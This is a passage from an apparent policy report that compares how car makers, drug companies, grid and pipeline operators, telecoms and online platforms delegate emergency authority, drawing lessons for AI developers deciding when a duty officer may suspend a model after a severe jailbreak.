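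In a third case, the regulator received wrong information. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Toyota Motor Corp will Pay $32.425 Million in Civil Penalties* (2019), the web copy of a December 2010 announcement, describes a 2004 recall in Japan of trucks whose steering rods could crack. Toyota told NHTSA at the time that it had no similar reports from the United States. A year later it recalled nearly a million U.S. vehicles for the same defect. In 2010, NHTSA learned of American complaints that Toyota hadn't disclosed in 2004. It's unclear from the announcement whether the people who wrote to NHTSA knew about these complaints.

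American staff also lacked equipment. Until about 2010, Toyota kept only one device in the United States that could read the crash recorders in its cars, and called it a prototype. So even if Toyota had let Lentz order recalls, he would have had to decide without some of the evidence from American crashes.

An AI developer could have the same problem with jailbreaks. Two offices might receive reports of the same technique in different languages and with different descriptions, and each might treat its report as an isolated case. A duty officer therefore needs to see reports from every office, preferably with the prompts attached so that engineers can compare them.

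### Five working days from a determination

American law requires car makers to report a defect no more than five working days after it "has been determined to be safety related" (NHTSA, *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, 2020). As early as 1971, the truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days instead, according to a reply by Carter (1971) in *FMVSR Interpretation*.

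The first report need only name the manufacturer, identify the vehicles that may be affected and describe the defect. Other details, such as the plan for fixing the vehicles, can follow within five working days after the manufacturer confirms them. A manufacturer therefore has no good reason to delay the report until it has a remedy.

The weakness is that the five days begin only when someone determines that a fault is a safety defect, not when a customer complains or an engineer reproduces the fault. NHTSA can make that determination itself, but the maker usually has the evidence first. If only a division in Japan can make it for the company, American staff may know about a problem for months before the five days begin. The company can also put off the deadline indefinitely by continuing to investigate.

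Toyota's sticky pedals show how this can happen. Lentz said Toyota told NHTSA about the American cases in November 2009, as soon as it knew of them, but that the matter was still under investigation in December. NHTSA contended that Toyota had known of the defect since late September, according to MPR News' *U.S. Gov't says Toyota accepted record $16.4M fine* (2010). By that account, the report was due in early October and came more than three months late. Toyota replied that it had investigated in good faith and hadn't tried to hide a defect, but acknowledged that it could have shared information better within its global operations.

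A regulator can thus argue afterwards that a company made its determination earlier than it admits. The rule gives the regulator some evidence by requiring the maker to submit a chronology of the events behind its determination, including when it received warranty claims and field reports. But this only helps NHTSA punish a delay after it has happened.

The rule didn't require Toyota to make the decision in Japan. For an imported car, NHTSA accepts a report from either the foreign manufacturer or the American importer as compliance by both. Toyota could have let its American staff make that decision and file the report, at least for imports.

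A nuclear plant's 15-minute time limit avoids most of this problem because it can start before anyone has confirmed the cause. Anthropic's time limit for severe jailbreaks is closer to the car rule because it starts only after confirmation. It would be stronger with a second limit on how long the company may take to confirm.

### Fines and a criminal charge

| Date | What the penalty was for | Amount |
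|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | Late notice of sticky pedals | $16.375 million |
| December 2010 | Late notice of pedals trapped by floor mats | $16.375 million |
| December 2010 | Late notice of defective steering rods | $16.05 million |
| 2012 | Late notice of floor-mat trapping in another Lexus model | $17.35 million |
| March 2014 | Misleading consumers about the two acceleration problems | $1.2 billion |

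The three penalties of 2010 totaled $48.8 million. Each was the legal maximum, and Toyota paid them without admitting that it had broken the law. The maximum for a single penalty was less than a sixth of what Toyota's Washington office thought it had saved with the limited mat recall, so it probably did little to deter delay.

The 2014 payment settled a more serious accusation. In its agreement with prosecutors, Toyota admitted that it had concealed information and made deceptive statements about both problems (U.S. Department of Justice, *Toyota Motor Corporation*, 2014). Prosecutors charged it with wire fraud but agreed to defer the case for three years. Part of what had looked like slow decision-making was therefore deception. A regional officer with recall authority might have prevented some of the delay, but only if colleagues had told that officer the truth.

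### How Toyota moved authority to its regions

Toyota began to change its recall process while Congress was still holding hearings. Lentz said that a North American would join the committee that recommended recalls, and that the region would get a way to override the committee. In testimony on 2 March 2010, Toyota (2010) promised a new Regional Product Safety Executive and more decision-making power over recalls for its North American operations. It also appointed an American executive as the region's chief quality officer (Toyota, *Excerpts of James Lentz's Testimony*). Technicians would inspect cars after reports of unintended acceleration, within 24 hours if possible.

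These changes gave Americans more influence, including a seat on a committee, but it isn't clear that any one American was delegated the authority to order a recall. A later Toyota press release mentions "greater autonomy to make proactive recall decisions", but the panel wrote only that North American executives were now directly involved in the decisions.

The panel approved of including them but warned that committees can be slow when a safety problem is urgent, and suggested that Toyota consider another way to make decisions in emergencies. It also recommended a chief safety officer for each local market and suggested a single chief executive for North America. These changes would have brought Toyota closer to the arrangement for medicines in Europe, where each company must name one person responsible for safety.

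There is little evidence on whether the reforms worked. In May 2011 the panel hadn't yet examined their effects. The 2012 penalty is a bad sign, because the regulator raised a pattern that Toyota already had reports of. According to Auto Remarketing's *Toyota Agrees to Pay NHTSA $17.35 Million in Single Highest Civil Penalty*, NHTSA noticed a trend of trapped pedals in the 2010 Lexus RX 350 and contacted Toyota in May 2012. A month later, Toyota said it knew of 63 alleged incidents since 2009.

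But this is one model, and some of the incidents may have happened before the reforms. A better test would compare how long Toyota took to go from the first reports of a defect to a recall before and after 2010. The 2014 agreement also required an independent monitor to check whether information about American accidents was reaching the region's chief quality officer and its product safety executive. Prosecutors evidently didn't assume that the new posts were enough.

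### Repairing cars and switching off a model

A car recall is slow even after someone has ordered it. By late February 2010, Toyota's dealers were repairing about 50,000 cars a day, with some dealers working around the clock. At that rate, the 2.3 million cars in the sticky-pedal recall alone would have taken more than six weeks. While they waited, owners could keep driving, and those worried about floor mats could take the mats out themselves.

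Suspending a hosted AI model takes effect within hours, even for customers the fault didn't endanger, but the company can reverse it just as quickly. Toyota couldn't have recovered the cost of millions of unnecessary repairs. A developer that suspends a model at night and finds in the morning that the warning was false has lost a night's service and some of its customers' trust. The case for letting a duty officer act alone is therefore stronger for a short suspension than for a car recall, provided someone more senior reviews the suspension soon.

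The two also differ in how the repair reaches users. For some older cars, Toyota offered new software that would cut engine power when the driver braked, but a dealer had to install it in each car, and some cars had chips that nobody could rewrite. The host of an AI model can install a better safety classifier once and protect every user. Developing the classifier is the slow part, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

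People who have downloaded a model are harder to reach than car owners. Car makers must keep lists of the owners they notify about a recall, so they can write to those owners again. A developer that has published a model's weights generally doesn't know who has copies.

Waiting five working days or flying to headquarters would also take far too long for an urgent request about a model. Yet a regulator outside the United States could easily be in the position NHTSA was in in 2009. If it telephones an American developer's local office, it may reach people who handle sales or public policy and have to ask headquarters in California about everything else. The developer could give a regional duty officer the authority to close accounts or restrict access in that region. That authority would be less useful for a fault in the model itself. Toyota sold different cars, pedals and mats in different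 countries, but a jailbreak that works in London will usually work in Tokyo as well. The regional officer would therefore need a quick way to reach someone who can suspend the model everywhere.

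## Medicines in Europe: one responsible person, available at all times

A company that sells a medicine in the European Union must name one person who is responsible for monitoring its safety (pharmacovigilance). That person must live and work in the EU. The regulator therefore has a named contact in the market who sees safety reports from everywhere, which is much of what Toyota lacked in the United States in 2009. It is less clear how much that person can decide.

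On 25 November 2026 the European Parliament approved a reform of the EU medicines law that establishes this role, and the reform enters into force on 23 December. Most of its provisions won't apply until December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). Until then companies follow the existing rules, most of them based on Directive 2001/83/EC, which the new directive repeals. A compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in February shows what the negotiators meant to keep, though the published wording may differ in places.

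### The qualified person and the back-up

Article 104 of the old directive requires a company to have a suitably qualified person responsible for drug safety "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. The February text keeps those words. The company gives the person's name and contact details to national regulators and to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which handles medicines authorised for the whole EU. The oil industry's "qualified individual" has a similar title but a different job.

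The qualified person sets up and maintains the system the company uses to collect reports of side effects and look for patterns in them. EU guidance also makes this person the regulators' single contact point on drug safety, 24 hours a day. A national regulator can also ask for a local contact who reports to the qualified person. Belgium requires its local contact to be reachable at all hours and have the language skills to deal with people there, according to EMA's *Information on the Member States requirement for the nomination of a pharmacovigilance* (2024).

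Nobody can always be available, so the company must have a back-up for absences. Under the guidance, regulators should be able to reach the back-up through the qualified person's own contact details. An official who calls at 3 a.m. therefore needs only one number. The qualified person must also make sure that the back-up has the information to do the job, since a back-up who hasn't seen recent reports can do little except take a message. Whether the back-up is well informed is harder to check from outside than whether they can be reached.

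The qualified person needn't be a doctor, but if they lack basic medical training, the company must have a medically trained person assist them. Similarly, an AI developer could pair a duty officer from its legal team with an engineer.

### Authority to influence

EU rules require the company to give its qualified person "sufficient authority to influence" its safety monitoring and the quality system behind it. The company must set out the person's duties in a job description and show their place in an organisation chart. SPOT's *Responsible person for pharmacovigilance system*, a Slovenian government page, mentions one specific power: enough authority over the master file, which describes the company's safety system, to keep the file accurate.

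The guidance expects the qualified person to know about new safety problems and to help prepare the company's response, such as restricting a medicine's use. But EU law doesn't expressly let this person restrict or withdraw a medicine against management's wishes. The role guarantees that someone is reachable, and it includes delegated authority over urgent restrictions only if the company writes that into the job.

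European medicines law has another "qualified person", who works in manufacturing and has a narrower role but more power. This person must certify each batch before the company can sell it, so they can block a batch on their own. They are also personally accountable, because a member state may provide for suspending them while it investigates a failure to do the job.

The two jobs probably differ because they involve different kinds of decisions. A batch either meets its specification or doesn't, and holding it back for a day rarely hurts anyone. Restricting a medicine takes it away from some patients who may need it, and there is usually no agreed threshold for how much risk is too much. A developer may likewise find it easier to fully delegate a decision when it can write down the criteria beforehand, as it can for closing certain kinds of accounts.

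### What inspectors check and what they have found

Inspectors can ask for the master file at any time, and the company must supply it within seven days. They compare it with what they find at the company, including the qualified person's training, job description and back-up. EU inspection guidance also directs them to check whether the person sees audit reports and performance figures and can act on them. This last check matters most for delegated authority, because a company can easily give someone authority in a job description that managers ignore in practice.

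In 2012, British inspectors found that the drug company Roche had about 80,000 reports from a US patient support programme that it had not assessed for possible side effects. More than 15,000 were about patients who had died, possibly from the diseases being treated. The law required Roche to have a qualified person in Europe throughout this time. Either that person didn't know about the reports, or they knew and couldn't get the company to deal with them. EMA later concluded that the reports didn't change the balance of benefits and risks for the medicines involved, but nobody could have known that until the reports were assessed.

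The main worry about the role is that it can make one person answerable for a worldwide system they don't control. This worry is greater when the company hires its qualified person from a service firm, as many small companies do, because the contractor sees only the data the client passes on. New EU rules, fully applicable since 12 February 2026, have strengthened the requirements on outsourcing and on how companies organise their safety work, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats. The rules may make it clearer who is supposed to do what, but a client can still disregard good advice.

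The qualified person has some leverage. Regulators already know who holds the role, and a company that overrules that person on a safety question may have to explain why at the next inspection. It is hard to say how often this changes a decision, since companies have no reason to publish their internal arguments.

### Restrict first, justify within 15 days

A company normally needs the regulator's approval before it makes an important change to the terms on which it sells a medicine, such as the dose or the patients who may take it. The exception is an urgent safety restriction, which the 2021 text of Regulation 1234/2008 (reproduced by Eurlexa, 2021) defines as an interim change prompted by new information about safe use. For example, a company might lower the maximum dose or tell doctors not to give the medicine to people with heart disease. Article 22 sets out the procedure.

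1. The company restricts the medicine on its own initiative because of a risk to public health.
2. It immediately informs the national regulators concerned, or EMA if the medicine has an EU-wide authorisation.
3. If no regulator objects within 24 hours of receiving this information, the restriction counts as accepted.
4. Within 15 days of starting the restriction, the company applies for a formal change to the authorisation, with its evidence.

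Suppose a company restricts a medicine at 8 p.m. on a Tuesday and the regulators receive its message at 8:30. If they raise no objection by 8:30 p.m. on Wednesday, the restriction stands, and the company has 15 days from Tuesday to file its full application. A regulator can also impose a restriction (the European Commission does this for EU-wide authorisations), and the company then has the same 15 days to apply.

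Under Article 22, a cautious step stays in place if regulators say nothing. On the Claymore platform, by contrast, the manager kept pumping oil towards Piper Alpha because nobody told him to stop. The exception covers only cautious steps, so a company can't use it to sell a medicine to more people.

In practice, companies seem to act less unilaterally than the regulation suggests. A trade summary of EMA's advice, *New Questions and Answers about the Centralised Procedure*, describes a company submitting its proposed restriction to EMA's scientific committee, which assesses it within 24 hours before EMA replies. This is closer to a very fast approval, which allows badly worded advice to doctors to be corrected but is somewhat slower.

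Article 22 also sets no deadline for the company to decide to act. Both of its deadlines run only from that decision, so a company can postpone them by continuing to study its reports, much as Toyota could postpone its deadline of five working days. The procedure helps a company that is willing to act, but if a company is reluctant, regulators have to rely on their power to impose the restriction.

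Even after a restriction is accepted, the people who prescribe the medicine have to be told, because a doctor who doesn't know about it will go on prescribing as before. Companies usually write to them. A list kept by EMA includes a letter of 10 August 2026 restricting the use of Litfulo, a treatment for hair loss.

AI developers don't need a regulator's approval to pause a model, so they might find the steps most useful inside the company. A duty officer could restrict a model, tell the executives immediately and write up the reasons later. The restriction would stand unless an executive objected.

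The reform may change the 24-hour and 15-day limits. The Council's February text leaves the detailed procedures to rules that the Commission will write later, but it says those rules should include procedures for making some changes immediately and notifying the regulator afterwards.

A company can go further and stop selling a medicine altogether. EMA's guidance on urgent reviews explains that telling a regulator the medicine was withdrawn over safety concerns can trigger such a review across the EU. Other countries then learn of a problem that the company might have treated as local. Toyota's 2000 recall of a floor mat in Britain had no such effect in North America.

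### Recalls that can start before anyone knows the cause

When a manufacturing fault affects particular batches, the company recalls them. An EU manufacturing rule, *Article 13 Complaints and product recall*, requires manufacturers to have an effective system for recalling medicines "promptly and at any time". They must also tell the regulator about any defect that could lead to a recall.

Chapter 8 of the European Commission's *EU Guidelines for Good Manufacturing Practice for Medicinal Products* (2014) recognises that a company may have to start a recall before it has found the cause or full extent of a defect. An unfinished investigation therefore does not justify leaving a dangerous batch on sale. An earlier version of the chapter, *Complaints and Product Recall*, called for a designated person, normally independent of sales and marketing, to run recalls. The current chapter allows for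 several people but keeps the preference for independence. A developer could apply the same principle by ensuring that its duty officer doesn't report to whoever is responsible for a model's revenue.

Regulators sort defects by severity. In a presentation for EMA, Cockburn describes class 1 defects as potentially life-threatening or a serious risk to health, and class 2 defects as ones that could cause illness or the wrong treatment. Class 3 covers recalls where the defect may not be a significant hazard, including some that the regulator didn't require. Having a minor category makes it easier to act early, as with the lowest emergency level at a nuclear plant.

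*Complaints and Recalls* requires companies to check periodically that their recall arrangements work, both during and outside office hours. They must also consider whether to hold a practice recall, and document and justify their evaluation. In a typical practice recall, staff choose a batch that the company has already sold and time how long they take to trace every pack through the distribution records, without asking anyone to return the medicine. They may also call the out-of-hours numbers.

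A rehearsed recall tests records and telephone numbers well, but it tests judgement less well because the person in charge knows that ordering the recall will have no real consequences. A developer could similarly rehearse a suspension by contacting every cloud reseller at night and timing how long each takes to confirm that it is ready to cut off access.

### Viracept, June to October 2007

Roche recalled the HIV medicine Viracept under the older rules, which already required companies to be able to start a recall at any time. After complaints that some tablets smelled strange, Roche found that they contained ethyl mesylate, a chemical that can damage DNA. It had formed when an acid used in making the drug reacted with cleaning alcohol left in a tank.

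Roche began recalling the medicine in Europe on 6 June 2007. On 21 June, EMA's scientific committee recommended suspending its authorisation, and the European Commission suspended it in August. On 20 September, after Roche had dealt with the contamination, the committee recommended lifting the suspension, and the Commission lifted it in October.

The recall itself put patients at risk. They had to contact their doctors and switch to another treatment, because people who stop taking HIV medicine can become seriously ill or develop a resistant form of the virus. In 2008, after animal studies, EMA's committee concluded that the contaminated tablets hadn't increased patients' risk of cancer. The danger was smaller than it had seemed, but Roche could hardly have kept selling the tablets for a year while waiting for those studies.

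Roche had recalled Viracept quickly and on its own about two months before the Commission suspended the authorisation, so the suspension did little to protect patients from the contaminated tablets. However, it prevented Roche from selling the medicine again until regulators had examined how it had fixed the problem and given their agreement.

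## Power grids and pipelines: control rooms that can shut down without asking

Power grid operators may have only minutes to act, whereas a drug company deciding on a recall usually has days. One drastic option is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers so that overloaded lines don't fail and take down the rest of the network. Like suspending an AI model, load shedding harms people who have done nothing wrong in order to prevent something worse.

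### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Ontario that is home to about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

| Time | Event |
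|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room fails, and the operators don't notice |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line fails after touching a tree |
| 15:32 | A second line fails the same way |
| 15:41 | A third line fails for good |
| 15:45 | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 15:56 | PJM, the coordinator for a neighbouring region, warns FirstEnergy that its Sammis-Star line is dangerously overloaded |
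| 16:06 | Sammis-Star fails |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants are down |

Once the Sammis-Star line failed, nobody could have stopped the cascade. Investigators modelled what would have happened if FirstEnergy had shed 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before then. The current on the line would have dropped from 120% of its rating to 101%. The voltage at the Star substation would have risen from 90.8% of its normal level to 95.9%, just above the 95% that the area needed. The investigators concluded that this could have averted the blackout. The 1,500 megawatts was only about 2% of the load that the blackout eventually affected, and FirstEnergy would have needed to cut even less if it had acted sooner, because each failed line pushed more current onto the others.

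The operators already had the authority to do it. Industry policy made them responsible for relieving dangerous overloads, and the task force lists their failure to use that authority among the violations and other problems it found.

FirstEnergy's operators didn't use this authority mainly because they didn't know they were in an emergency. Without alarms, they relied on telephone calls and didn't believe what callers told them. The operator of a nearby nuclear plant rang three times in 11 minutes to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff thought the fault was on somebody else's system. They also kept separate handwritten logs and rarely shared information from the calls with each other.

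The supervisor recognised the danger at 15:45, which left about 20 minutes to act. Even that might not have been enough, because FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding and few switches that it could open remotely. Its plan for cutting customers off was meant for electricity shortages, when a utility rotates the cuts among groups of customers, and it involved sending people out to do the switching. The operators also had no simulator training for emergencies.

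PJM's warning at 15:56 ran into a different problem, which was that FirstEnergy couldn't confirm the overload. The two organisations were using different emergency ratings for the same line. FirstEnergy used 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure of how much power a line carries), while PJM used 1,076. A flow between those figures would have been an emergency to PJM but acceptable to FirstEnergy. Anthropic and the White House had a similar difficulty in June 2026, when they had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak.

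Nobody above FirstEnergy stepped in. MISO, the regional coordinator, lacked formal authority over FirstEnergy because the company hadn't signed the necessary agreement. The task force thought MISO should have told FirstEnergy to act anyway. But MISO had a limited view of FirstEnergy's system and some of its information was out of date, so it probably wouldn't have known what to order.

### Protecting the person who cuts the power

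The task force recommended that legislators and regulators shield anyone who sheds load under approved guidelines from lawsuits, and state publicly that such load shedding is not a sign of operator failure. It warned that without these assurances, organisations and individual operators might hesitate for fear of liability or retaliation.

The task force gives no evidence that this fear held anyone back in Ohio. The recommendation is for an operator who does see the emergency coming. If the operator cuts off Cleveland and the grid survives, the public sees a blackout with no catastrophe to justify it, whereas if the operator waits and the grid collapses, the blame spreads across several companies. An operator who wants to keep their job therefore has a reason to wait, even with the authority to act.

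American law gives power companies some protection. Bloomberg Law's *Can You Sue When the Power Goes Out?* (2021) describes broad legal protection for them after most weather-related blackouts. Under the federal regulation *10 C.F.R. § 205.390*, a company doesn't commit a violation if it has to break a reliability rule to comply with a federal grid emergency order. Neither protection stops an employer from punishing the operator who made the decision. Whether to protect the operator is largely up to the company, as it would be at an AI developer.

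The guidelines also have to say whom to cut off. During a winter storm in February 2021, grid operators carried out the largest controlled load shed in US history, according to *Technical Rationale and Justification for EOP-011-4 and EOP-NEW* (2023) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards. In Texas, where most of the cuts took place, they probably prevented a grid collapse that could have lasted weeks. But many homes stayed dark for days in freezing weather, and some of the cuts hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the shortage worse. The operators were right to act quickly, but utilities should have identified those gas facilities before the storm. A developer that may have to suspend a model at night has the same reason to identify in advance which customers can't safely lose access.

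### When an operator may refuse an instruction

In 2003 the reliability rules were voluntary. Congress provided for mandatory ones in 2005, and companies have faced penalties for breaking them since 2007.

The rules set up a chain of command. A reliability coordinator oversees a large region, and transmission operators run the high-voltage lines within it. They can instruct power plants and the local companies that deliver electricity to customers. A transmission operator must keep its area reliable "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions", according to the rule quoted in an audit worksheet from NERC (2020), so one that sees a danger and does nothing may be breaking the rules.

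This duty falls on the company, which has to pass the authority on to whoever is on shift. A retired NERC standard was more explicit. Auditors looked for written procedures that let operators shed load without approval from more senior staff. That is a good test for an AI developer too, because an outsider can check it by reading one document.

A company that receives an instruction has to follow it, with few exceptions. NERC's *Standard TOP-001-3*, an earlier version of the current rules, allows it to refuse in two situations:

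- it can't physically carry out the instruction;
- carrying it out would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements.

NERC's *TOP-001-6* requires a company that can't comply with an instruction to tell the transmission operator. If the company relies on a safety or legal requirement, it must be able to produce a copy of it afterwards. It can't refuse on the grounds that the instruction is expensive, that customers will complain, or that it doubts the danger is real. It can raise those objections once the grid is stable.

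Under a rule like this, Anthropic could have refused to bar only foreign nationals on 12 June, because it could not tell them apart from other users. Its main objection, that the jailbreak was minor, would not have been grounds for refusing to suspend both models.

Whether AI developers should accept such a duty depends on who would give the instructions. A reliability coordinator has certified staff who watch live data from the grid, and companies can usually restore power within hours of an instruction to cut it. The officials who called Anthropic had no comparable data on how people were using Fable 5, and the suspension lasted nearly three weeks. Obeying first and arguing later is reasonable if the company can argue its case the next morning, but harder to defend if it has no quick way to get the decision reviewed.

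Even a willing company may be unable to comply in time. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* describes an emergency in south-west Michigan on 23 June 2010, when American Electric Power couldn't shed load quickly enough, partly because it had no remote control over its equipment in some areas. FirstEnergy had been short of remote switches seven years earlier. The equivalent at an AI company would be a duty officer who is allowed to suspend a model but has to wake an engineer to do it.

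### Repeating the instruction back

To prevent misunderstandings, someone who receives a spoken instruction in an emergency also repeats it back under NERC's communications standard, though not necessarily word for word. The person who gave the instruction then confirms the repetition is right or gives the instruction again.

Suppose that at 4:05 a coordinator tells a utility to shed 200 megawatts by 4:10. If the utility's operator answers that they will shed 200 megawatts in ten minutes, the coordinator can hear that the operator has the wrong deadline and correct it. The exchange takes a few seconds, and control rooms record their calls, so investigators can check it later.

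According to one US official, Amodei had to phone Lutnick back on 12 June to learn that the goal was a complete shutdown. If he had repeated the demand in his own words during their first call about the letter ("you want both models off for everyone, including Americans"), Lutnick could have confirmed it then. If Kaieda and Edano had done the same at Fukushima, they would probably have learned that Shimizu meant to keep essential workers at the plant.

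The practice confirms only what the caller wants. An operator can repeat a mistaken instruction perfectly.

### San Bruno: 95 minutes to close the valves

Gas and oil pipelines also have control rooms, but the one at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) was of little use on 9 September 2010, when a large gas pipeline burst under a residential area of San Bruno, California, and the gas caught fire. Eight people died and 38 homes burned down. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

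The National Transportation Safety Board found that the company had no detailed procedure for a break of this size and no single person clearly in command. The control room's screens showed the pressure falling, but staff had to close the nearest valves by hand. An off-duty mechanic saw the fire on the news, suspected a broken transmission line and set off for the valves with a colleague. The board concluded that the slow response had made the damage worse and that automatic or remotely controlled valves would have shortened the response.

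A 2022 federal rule requires such valves, or equivalent technology, on many new and replaced pipelines. Operators must close the valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. PG&E could technically have met that limit even if it had taken an hour to decide that its pipeline had burst, so the rule also requires operators to have procedures for identifying ruptures quickly.

### Colonial Pipeline: an hour to decide, 15 minutes to stop

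Colonial Pipeline runs from Texas to New Jersey and carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of the company's business computers. Criminals had locked the company's files and wanted money to unlock them.

Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, later told the Senate that the employee alerted a control-room supervisor, who ordered the whole pipeline to stop. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and finished by 6:10. Blount himself decided that day to pay a ransom of about $4.4 million. This division seems sensible, because the supervisor took the urgent step, which the company could reverse, and left the chief executive to decide whether to pay criminals.

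Colonial didn't begin restarting the line until the evening of 12 May, more than five days after the shutdown. Drivers in the south-east rushed to fill their tanks, more than 10,000 filling stations ran out of fuel, and the average US petrol price rose above $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014.

The shutdown may also have been unnecessary. The attackers had entered the business network, but investigators later found no sign that they had reached the computers controlling the pumps and valves. Colonial might have been able to keep fuel moving while it checked those computers.

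But the supervisor didn't know that at 5 a.m. If the attackers had reached the controls, they might have caused a spill or a fire somewhere along 5,500 miles of pipeline. Stopping the line for a few hours to find out was a reasonable precaution, and a stoppage that short would have caused far less trouble at filling stations. Most of the damage came from the five days that followed and from panic buying.

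The federal pipeline safety regulator later took a similar view. In 2022 it proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million against Colonial, alleging among other things that the company had not planned properly for a manual restart and that this had contributed to the shortages. Along with the supervisor's authority to stop the pipeline, Colonial needed a plan for restarting it. Anthropic's models were easier to restart in June 2026, but agreeing on terms with the government still took weeks.

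### A cybersecurity coordinator at all hours

Colonial told the FBI about the attack that day but didn't tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps companies defend their networks. CISA heard about it from the FBI.

About three weeks later, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which also oversees pipeline security, issued a directive to operators of critical pipelines. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), it mainly required them to report cybersecurity incidents within 12 hours and to appoint a coordinator whom the government could reach at any time. Operators had seven days to name the coordinator and an alternate in writing (National Security Archive, 2021). TSA could move this fast because the law lets it skip public consultation when it decides that transport security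 needs immediate action.

TSA has revised the directive several times. *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D* (2024) gives operators 24 hours to report an incident after identifying it, up from 12. Its definition of an incident includes events still under investigation as possible attacks, so an operator can't wait to report until it knows the cause. If some required information isn't available, the operator reports what it has and sends the rest within 24 hours of getting it.

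That version expired on 29 May 2025, and it isn't clear which text replaced it. Its two main duties seem to have continued. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Security Paperwork Gets Another Routine TSA Extension* (2025) summarises a notice of 2 June 2025 in which TSA asked to keep collecting incident reports and coordinators' contact details. In May 2026, TSA was dropping the cybersecurity assessment, a different requirement of the directive, from one of its information collections.

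A broader rule would require companies across critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) notes that Congress passed the underlying law in 2022 and that CISA has missed a statutory deadline. The rule was still pending in late September (Poireault, *US*, 2026). TSA's emergency directive, by contrast, took three weeks, though it covers far fewer companies and TSA has to keep renewing it.

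Under the 2024 directive, the coordinator and any alternates must be US citizens who are eligible for a security clearance. Eligibility makes it easier for officials to share secret intelligence with them when necessary, though it isn't itself a clearance. On 12 June, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. A contact with a clearance might have been able to see more, if officials had been willing to show it. But many AI researchers aren't American, so a citizenship rule for AI developers could exclude some of the people best able to judge the evidence. The matching rules for railways are looser. Since January 2026, TSA has required coordinators who aren't US citizens to belong to a vetted-traveller programme such as Global Entry, or to another programme with a comparable security check.

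The directive doesn't give the coordinator power to stop a pipeline. If TSA calls at 3 a.m. with a warning, the coordinator has to pass it to the control room, where a supervisor can act on it. The extra step takes a few minutes, but it spares the person running the pipeline from also having to answer the government's questions, as Yoshida had to during the Fukushima accident. This arrangement works only if the coordinator has the control room's number and the supervisor has been told to take the call seriously.

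## Telecoms and online platforms: legal orders at any hour

Like AI developers, telephone companies and online platforms serve millions of people from systems they control, and they can cut off one customer or hand over that customer's data without affecting anyone else. Governments routinely send them legal orders, so whoever answers has to judge quickly whether an order is genuine and lawful.

### Wiretaps in the United States

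The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, known as CALEA, requires American telephone companies to be able to intercept calls for police who have proper legal authority. Under a rule of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), 47 CFR 1.20003, each carrier must appoint a senior officer or employee who is responsible for interceptions. That person has to make sure that nobody can start one on the carrier's premises unless three conditions hold, which a copy of the rules on omb.report sets out:

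- there is appropriate legal authorization, such as a court order;
- the carrier has authorized it under its own procedures;
- an individual officer or employee of the carrier takes the step that starts it.

Because of the third condition, the police can't switch on a wiretap by themselves.

Police must be able to reach a carrier's senior officer or another designated contact at any hour, according to FindLaw's *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control*. Under the FCC's *SSI Plan Checklist*, carriers are to file the senior officer's name and job description and a way to reach the contacts day and night. One senior officer is therefore accountable for every interception, but a colleague can take calls at night.

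The telecom employee who reviews an order has the fairly narrow task of checking that it is valid and covers the right telephone line. A judge has usually already decided whether the police have good enough grounds, although in some emergencies federal law lets the police start first and apply to a judge within 48 hours. No judge had looked at the evidence about Fable 5 before the government called Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Whoever handles a request like that has to judge the danger as well as the paperwork, which makes the decision harder to delegate.

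A carrier that discovers unauthorised access to a lawful interception must tell the affected police agency within a reasonable time. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA said that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies and copied some information that police had sought under court orders. If officials ever ask an AI developer for a switch they can operate themselves, the developer should consider that spies would want to use it too.

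CALEA probably doesn't apply to AI developers. Its definition of a carrier, reproduced on CustomsMobile, covers telephone companies, mobile companies, and services that replace a substantial part of the local telephone exchange.

### The EU's one-hour removal order

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* lets authorities in any member state order hosting providers to take down terrorist content. These are companies that store what users post and show it to the public, such as social networks and file-sharing sites. The regulation excludes private messages and probably most chatbot conversations. Albus describes it in *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed* as the first EU law to set binding rules on how these companies moderate illegal content.

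Each provider must have a contact point that can receive orders electronically, and must publish its details and the languages it works in. The provider has one hour from receiving an order to carry it out, so it can't leave the inbox unattended overnight, even though the article on contact points doesn't expressly require anyone to be there at night.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a legal representative there and give that representative the powers and resources to comply with orders. Toyota's American sales company would not have met a similar requirement in 2009, because its president couldn't authorise a recall.

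The order must include the exact web address of the content, the reasons it counts as terrorist, and instructions for appealing. It also carries the authority's electronic signature and a time stamp. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no comparable reasons.

| Starting event | What follows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| An authority prepares its first order to a provider | The authority explains the procedure and deadlines | At least 12 hours before the order, except in a justified emergency |
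| The provider receives an order | The provider removes the content or blocks it throughout the EU | 1 hour |
| The provider receives an order from another country's authority | The provider may ask the authority in its home country to review the order | 48 hours |
| The home authority receives that request | The home authority decides | 72 hours |

The home authority also gets its own copy of every cross-border order and can review it within 72 hours without waiting for a request.

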